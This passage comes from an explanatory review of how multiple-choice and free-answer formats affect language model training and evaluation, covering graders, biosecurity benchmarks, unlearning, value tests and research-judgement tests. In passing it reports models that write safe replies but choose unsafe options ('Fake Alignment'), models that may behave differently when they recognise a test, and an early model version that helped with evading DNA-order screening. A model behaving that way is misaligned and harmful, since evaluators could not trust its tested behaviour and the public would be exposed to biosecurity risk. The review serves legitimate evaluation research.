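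The free-form answers needed a grader, so the team turned to answer matching. Its first grader sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected the same correct answer, such as 524,288 when the reference was 2¹⁹. The team picked 456 difficult cases that this grader had handled inconsistently. It was right on 82.7% of them, while a second grader, which reasoned before deciding, was right on 99.3% but used far more computing power. Because of how the cases were picked, the gap would be smaller on ordinary answers. Both graders were more than 98% accurate on the training examples.

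ByteDance's team also expected written reasoning to make the second grader harder to fool, although the mathematics training described earlier suggested the opposite. The team did not report how often its graders were fooled. It also did not report a comparison of training with and without options, so its decision to convert the questions is weak evidence that this was the right choice, even though the team was experienced.

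Akter and colleagues compared training with and without answer options. About half of their main training data (293,000 of 589,000 questions) was multiple choice, although their project is sometimes listed among those that abandoned the format. In a side experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they removed the options from all of these multiple-choice questions and discarded the ones that no longer made sense. The model's average score on seven tests rose from 55.66% to 56.87%.

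More than half of that gain came from AMC23, a 40-question mathematics test on which the score rose from 60% to 65%, or two more correct answers. Scores rose by one to three points on the multiple-choice tests MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA, and fell by less than a point on MMLU-Pro, AGIEval and another mathematics test. Akter and colleagues attribute the improvement to the loss of the guessing advantage, but differences this small could easily have other causes, including the discarded questions.

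Their work also shows the drawbacks of a free-answer format when the grading is crude. They graded by exact text comparison, so they threw out any open question whose answer was longer than ten words. Even in multiple choice, asking the model to write out the chosen option as well as its letter lowered the average by 1.2 points. This is probably because the model got no reward when it picked the right option but changed a word in copying it.

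### Does each format help mainly on its own kind of test?

Guo and colleagues argue for keeping the options and improving them, while Liu and colleagues argue for removing them. Guo's team found gains mostly on multiple-choice tests and Liu's team found losses on free-answer tests, so both results could be true of the same model.

Training on free answers improved multiple-choice scores too, so the benefits of a training format are not always limited to its own kind of test. Scores rose for both of Liu and colleagues' models, and Akter and colleagues found small gains on three multiple-choice tests when they removed the options from the training questions. In Guo and colleagues' medical experiment, Llama did better after training with no options than with the original ones, on tests that were mostly multiple choice. Several other results do fit the idea that each format helps on its own kind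 of test, including the importance of matching the number of options, the habit of choosing A and B, and the fall in free-answer scores after multiple-choice training.

A model that has learned to work out answers therefore seems usually able to pick them from a list, but one that has learned to pick answers from a list may not be able to work them out.

The content of the questions matters as well as the format. Akter and colleagues trained copies of their model on one source at a time. After training only on multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training set, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 free-answer mathematics problems, fell from 48.3% to 22.0%. Its MMLU score also fell, from 74.2% to 69.8%, so the questions were poor training material even for MMLU. A different multiple-choice set, mostly written by language models, raised the MATH-500 score to 54.2%.

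Zhang and colleagues' results seem to be the main exception, since training on choices was accompanied by better writing, but their best model had also practised writing through the small reward-model term. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they added ViRL's own open questions to the multiple-choice ones. The 7B model kept its full gain on multiple-choice questions, and its score on the rewritten questions ended one point above the untrained model's instead of nearly four points below. A modest amount of practice in producing answers may prevent most of the harm, but neither team tested this by varying the amount.

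Guo and colleagues have already trained the same models on one set of medical questions with the original options, with curated options and with no options. The missing experiment, a fairly simple one, is to test those models on free-answer versions of the same medical exams. It would show whether better distractors teach a model medicine or only make it better at multiple-choice questions.

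## Multiple choice in tests of dangerous knowledge, values and judgement

Developers use some test scores to decide whether to release a model and what protections it needs. If the answer options help a model pick out laboratory knowledge that it couldn't have produced itself, the developer may restrict a model that poses little danger. But if the test leaves out the practical skills that matter in a laboratory, the developer may release a model that is more dangerous than its score suggests.

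### Checking that knowledge is gone

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover material close to dangerous knowledge, but leave out the most sensitive parts so that anyone can use the test. Researchers often try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, then check that its WMDP score has fallen while its scores on general tests such as MMLU have not.

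Random guessing would score about 25% on the biology questions, which have four options, but *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. A model could therefore lose all its knowledge of the subject and still score well above chance, making a successful removal of that knowledge look like a failure. A method could also appear to succeed while leaving the knowledge in place, if it lowered the score by damaging only the model's ability to compare options.

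*Deep Ignorance* tried to keep the knowledge out from the start by filtering documents on these topics out of the training data and training models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. It also trained an unfiltered model for comparison, stopping when the model reached 50% on the biology questions, only four points above the longest-option rule.

To get a better measure, they made two other versions of the test. One dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The other had 1,076 questions, and the model was never shown the options together. Instead, a program compared the probabilities the model gave to each option, much as Hangya and colleagues did with small models.

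Circuit breaking, the alternative to filtering, trains a finished model so that harmful material scrambles its internal processing. It did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice version but slightly worse on the other version, where the filtered models scored no better than chance. An attack that altered the models' internal activity was surprisingly effective in multiple choice but not in the other version. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If so, the multiple-choice score overstated how much dangerous knowledge the attack had recovered. Neither version requires a written answer, so neither directly measures what information a model could give someone.

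### Judging several statements at once

The Virology Capabilities Test is much harder to pass by guessing. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and a model scores only if it selects every true statement and no false one. A harmless example might describe a loaf that failed to rise, followed by six statements about the yeast, the water and the oven. There are 64 ways to mark six statements as true or false, and 1,024 ways to mark ten.

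This rule also widens the differences between scores. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 virology experts averaged 22.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%. If every question had six statements and mistakes on them were independent, the experts would have judged about 78% of the statements correctly (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.22) and the model about 91%. The model would still be clearly ahead, but by about 13 percentage points instead of 34. These estimates are rough, because someone who misunderstands the problem will probably misjudge several statements together.

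Guessing rarely works, but the statements still supply the possible explanations, which a person whose experiment has failed would have to think of. The test can therefore overstate how well a model would diagnose a problem from a description alone.

SecureBio, the nonprofit that runs the test, has also made a version more resistant to shortcuts. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on both versions, while experts scored 21.6% on the original. This suggests the shortcuts had little effect on the model's score, unless the new version is easier in some other way.

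Automatic marking errors matter more here than on an ordinary test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes instructions that used a placeholder beginning with a dollar sign to show where the chosen letters should go. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, which the marking program then treated as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before marking. Otherwise, the formatting error would have made these models look less capable, and therefore safer, than they were.

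### Laboratory questions with and without options

OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat. Two show the model options or statements and two ask for short answers. The last column counts every refusal as a success, because a model that declines a question may still know the answer.

| Test | Format | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Refusals counted as successes |
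|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Select all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Four options | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Short answer | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

ProtocolQA was originally multiple choice. Each question describes a published laboratory procedure with a serious error, gives the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI turned 108 of the questions into short-answer ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on the Meta model trained on records of running programs, keeps the options and uses 82 questions. The two developers' results therefore can't be compared directly. OpenAI's system card gives no multiple-choice score for GPT-6 Astra on these questions, so its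 option gain is unknown.

The model stayed below the threshold on only one test, which is open-ended, but it beat the threshold on TroubleshootingBench, which is also open-ended, so the answer options may not explain the other results. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about procedures that scientists had used themselves and that aren't available online. The thresholds also weren't all set in the same way. Most are based on the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile, but the 80% threshold for tacit knowledge comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

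The result of the tacit-knowledge test depended on how refusals were counted. Counting them as failures gives 63%, well below the threshold, and counting them as successes gives 90%. These two scores imply that the model answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and declined 16. SecureBio's method leaves out refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI uses the highest figure as a cautious upper bound, and treats the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry.

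Removing the options also doesn't always narrow a model's lead over people. Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download, scored 48.5% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which asks test-takers to select all the true statements, compared with a human reference score of 33%. On World-Class Biology, which asks for free answers, it scored 37.9%, compared with 14% for biologists with doctorates, so its lead was wider on the free-answer test. The change of format may not be the cause, because the two tests have different questions and a panel of three language models graded the free answers.

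To assess the danger of releasing Beam, Reflection AI compared it with other open-weight models, so its ranking matters as well as its score. Beam came first of 13 models on a 100-question test of knowledge about human pathogens, but it led the next model by only 0.3 points. It came eighth on World-Class Biology. A developer that used only one of these tests could reach a very different view of how Beam compares with models people can already download, depending on which one it chose.

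### What written questions miss

Even open-ended laboratory questions give the model a clear written account of what happened. In a real laboratory, someone has to notice that a result is wrong, take better measurements and decide which observations to believe. For this reason, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data. It notes that tests built from charts selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

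Scores on written questions and performance on longer tasks can also move in opposite directions. SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6% on World-Class Biology, down from 67.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and about the same as Sol on the human-pathogen test. But on six tasks in which an agent rebuilds biological AI models from published papers, a version of Astra without refusal training reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69%. The size of that gain is uncertain because there were so few tasks, but someone who looked only at the two written tests would have seen no improvement.

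OpenAI has since added a simulated laboratory test to its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). This covers more of the work than a quiz does, but a simulation can't show whether the model could handle real equipment and samples.

None of these tests measures how much a model helps a particular person. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research should measure this directly, as how much more a user can do with the model than without it. A model that scores 60% on a quiz might not help an expert who already knows the answers, or a novice who doesn't know what to ask. It might greatly help someone who can describe a problem but not solve it. OpenAI acknowledges that further studies of people working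 in laboratories could change its conclusion about GPT-6 Astra.

Written tests can still rule some models out, since a model that fails basic questions is unlikely to be much help with harder work. They become less useful as scores rise. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology tests no longer provide information about the latest models, which have recently improved mostly on the hardest tasks.

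### Opinions and safe behaviour

Researchers also use multiple choice to study models' values, where there may be no correct answer. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The four options run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral choice. Röttger and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that most earlier studies using the test had forced models to pick one of the four.

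When Röttger and colleagues stopped forcing models to choose an option on the Political Compass Test, the models gave substantively different answers. The answers also changed with the instruction used to force a choice, with the wording of the statement, and again when the models could respond in open-ended text. A model's position on the compass therefore depends partly on how the researcher asks. The test also has no option for a response that weighs both sides of a question, though such a response may fairly represent the model's usual behaviour.

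Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fake Alignment*, tested 14 models on safety questions in both open-ended and multiple-choice formats. Some models seemed safe in their open-ended responses but did badly when they had to choose between options. Wang and colleagues argue that these models had learned what a safe reply looks like without learning to recognise safe behaviour in other forms.

Suppose a model responds safely to 95 of 100 requests when it answers in its own words, but picks the safe option for only 60 of the 100 when they are multiple-choice. It is then safe in both formats on 55 to 60 requests. The open-ended score alone would not show the 35 to 40 requests on which the model wrote a safe reply but chose an unsafe option.

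A model that picks unsafe options may not have unsafe values. CodeLlama could write working programs but picked option B almost regardless of its content, and a model with the same habit would often pick unsafe options just because they are labelled B. Researchers can check for this by changing the order of the options and by asking harmless questions in the same format. If the model still favours unsafe options after these checks, that is better evidence that it prefers them.

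Forced choice can reveal a preference that a model doesn't state in free text. A model might write that two job applicants are equally good, yet consistently pick the one from a particular background when it has to name one. Forced choice is also the realistic test if an employer plans to use the model to select applicants, but it's a poorer guide to what the model would write for someone who asks about politics.

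Developers' tests of newer models rely heavily on free responses. Reflection AI uses a language model to label each reply as answering the request, refusing it or steering towards something safer. By this measure, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Both figures matter because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. OpenAI also tests conversations in which no single message shows that the user intends harm, and agents' actions as well as their replies.

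Open-ended tests can catch behaviour that a fixed list of options would probably leave out. SecureBio asked an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with some safeguards turned off, to help evade companies' checks on DNA orders. It refused only 2.1% of the requests. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion method. That reply falls between refusal and full compliance, and the help could still apply to a dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. All the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

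The published results for Beam and GPT-6 Astra show how these models respond in conversations and tasks, but don't include the same safety requests in multiple-choice form. They therefore don't show whether the mismatch that Wang and colleagues found has disappeared. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a free-response test, and OpenAI warns readers to keep this in mind when interpreting its results. A questionnaire with lettered options is presumably even easier to recognise.

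### Choosing between research proposals

Research judgement is another ability with no simple answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested it by giving models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which one experienced researchers preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about safety problems. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in twos and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and the researcher's preference in each pair was used as the correct answer.

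Scores from other researchers agreed with the key an estimated 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, using only pairs that another researcher had scored in full, gave 83% but covered only 50 of the 92 pairs. Before the discussions and the filtering, agreement was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The test therefore covers the cases on which researchers agree most easily. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

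The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the answer key 60% of the time, and most of the others were within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so 60% is only narrowly better than chance and the models are hard to rank on this task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

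Fable 5 matched the key on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, it matched the key on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. The instructions told models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations suggest that they often did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. At least some of the low scores therefore come from applying the wrong criterion, which hiding the question can partly correct.

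The order of the proposals also changed the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged the results from both orders. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which has 502 two-option questions about research and engineering decisions, counts a question as correct only if the model is right in both orders. A model that always picks the first option would score 50% with averaging and zero if it had to be right in both orders. Independent random guesses would score 50% and 25% on average, so scores from the two tests need different baselines.

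Fable 5 did about as well when it scored proposals one at a time instead of comparing them, and the preferences implied by its scores matched the key 58% of the time. Judging the proposals seems to be hard in either format. But the test may not give anyone enough time to judge well. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used little text to reason and couldn't search the web.

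A choice between two finished proposals also leaves out most of the work of research. The model doesn't have to find a problem worth studying, think of an approach, run an experiment, notice that a result is an error or abandon an idea that isn't working. And no one carries out the proposals to see which would have succeeded.

A model that does badly at choosing between two untested proposals could still be useful when it can test its ideas. Anthropic had AI agents develop methods for reducing measurable faults in models, such as deception. The best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But the agents had scores to guide them, which a reader of untested proposals lacks. Their success is therefore consistent with the poor results on *TASTE*, and it doesn't show that they could choose a good research question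 without such scores.

Some judgements can be checked against later outcomes instead of experts' preferences. In a test Turner describes, OpenAI gave a model unpublished experiments and asked for the probability that each would support a particular hypothesis. Laboratory results determined the correct answers, so a model could get credit for beating the experts. The test has only 21 results so far, and the model did not choose the hypotheses itself.
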